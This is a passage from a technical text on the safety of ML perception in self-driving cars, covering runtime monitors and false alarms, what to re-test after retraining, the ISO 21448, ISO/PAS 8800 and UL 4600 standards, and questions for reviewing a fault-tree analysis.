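The weakest assumption on perception permits every harmless error, but a monitor that doesn't know the true state of the world can only check a stricter version. On a long enough run of the taxiing experiment, such a monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm, whether or not the plane was about to leave the taxiway.

The braking car has this problem in an extreme form. A monitor that receives only the camera network's reports can't distinguish 16 misses from 16 frames of empty road, so it would raise an alarm every 1.6 seconds on a quiet street. The monitor needs another source to show that someone is there.

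Simple rules from other sensors can be just as disruptive. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system that uses a laser to stop the car for any object within braking distance. The rule is easy to check, but it treats a moving car ahead like a pedestrian. Miao and colleagues make low interference an explicit goal of their correction method, because a car that always brakes and stops would otherwise count as a solution. They treat this goal as a soft requirement and acknowledge that interference is hard to measure.

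Whatever rule the developer chooses, the monitor's specification has to be complete enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says it should contain the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who or what has the authority to resolve the alarm. For fog, the signal might be the distance at which the lidar still gets returns from the road, updated 10 times a second. If that distance falls to 12 m, the car has to slow to below 40 km/h before it reaches anyone hidden by the fog, so that it can stop in time. If a remote operator had to confirm the alarm first, the car would probably miss that deadline.

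### After retraining

A new version of a network leaves the fault tree's drawing mostly intact but removes much of the evidence behind it.

| What changes | Events to reassess | Dependence to measure again | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | c1, c2 | c1 with l1, and c1 with any monitor that reads the network's internal state | Zero-failure test, joint test, check for errors that cancel |
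| Lidar network | l1 | l1 with c1 | Zero-failure test, joint test |
| Monitor threshold | m | m with w, k and c2 | Tests in fog, in darkness and with a twisted mount, and a count of false alarms |
| Controller | All, because a persistent miss may now last a different number of frames | All | Derivation of the weakest assumption, then closed-loop simulation |

Retraining the camera network doesn't affect the weather or the mount, so the evidence for W and K still stands. If engineers recorded the joint test with automatic braking switched off, they can run the new network on those recordings instead of driving the test again. But once they have used the recordings to choose or improve the new version, a good result on them no longer predicts how it will do with new people. The 30,000 encounters behind a claimed miss rate of 0.0001 then can't support that claim for the new version, and a team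 that retrains every month would need 30,000 new ones each time. Keeping several unused batches in reserve is cheaper than collecting a new one in a hurry.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires a developer to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, such as that the function be at least as safe as a competent human driver. In the process Abbaspour and colleagues describe, the developer divides these criteria into measurable validation targets for classes of scenario and traces each cause at the bottom of a cause tree to a scenario class. For the braking car, the target for one part of c1 could be "no miss in 300 encounters with crouching people". The cut sets show which causes have to coincide, which helps the developer divide the risk among such targets.

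ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the developer must build a safety argument, derive safety requirements for the AI system, and link each of these to requirements on the data. The developer must also analyse the causes of AI errors, and Abbaspour and colleagues list fault trees among the suitable methods. After release, the developer must monitor the system in operation, and any modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to the road, even if the only change is a slight retraining of a camera network.

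UL 4600, the standard that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed for the freight train, centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for every claim. The developer has to justify the choices made, define measurements that would show during operation that a claim has become false, and update the case when the product changes. The standard doesn't prescribe an analysis method or a pass mark for perception. A path set fits well into a safety case because each assumption becomes a claim, and the rate at which vehicles on the road violate it becomes one of the measurements.

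### Questions for a finished analysis

A reviewer rarely has time to redo the analysis, but a few questions can show whether the conclusions deserve trust.

| Question | Worrying answer | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| How would you tell whether C1 held in last Tuesday's near miss? | "The network has 99 per cent recall." | A rate does not describe an encounter, so the event has no clear definition. |
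| Which single events cause the hazard? | "None. We have two sensors." | The sensors may share a mount, a computer or labelling instructions. |
| How many pedestrians did both channels miss? | "None in 2,000 encounters." | The joint miss rate could still be 0.15 per cent. |
| How often does the monitor fail in fog? | "It is 98 per cent accurate overall." | The cut set needs the failure rate in fog, and most of the test was probably in clear air. |
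| What did the monitor learn from? | "The same images as the network." | It may overlook the same people. |
| What does the car do after a false alarm, and how often does that happen? | "We haven't counted." | Operators may raise the threshold later to stop the interruptions, which changes m. |
| Which version of each network did you test? | "The previous one, but the update was minor." | The update may have changed which people both networks miss. |
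| Which incidents did the tree fail to explain? | "There haven't been any." | The team may be recording only collisions, and so learning nothing from near misses. |
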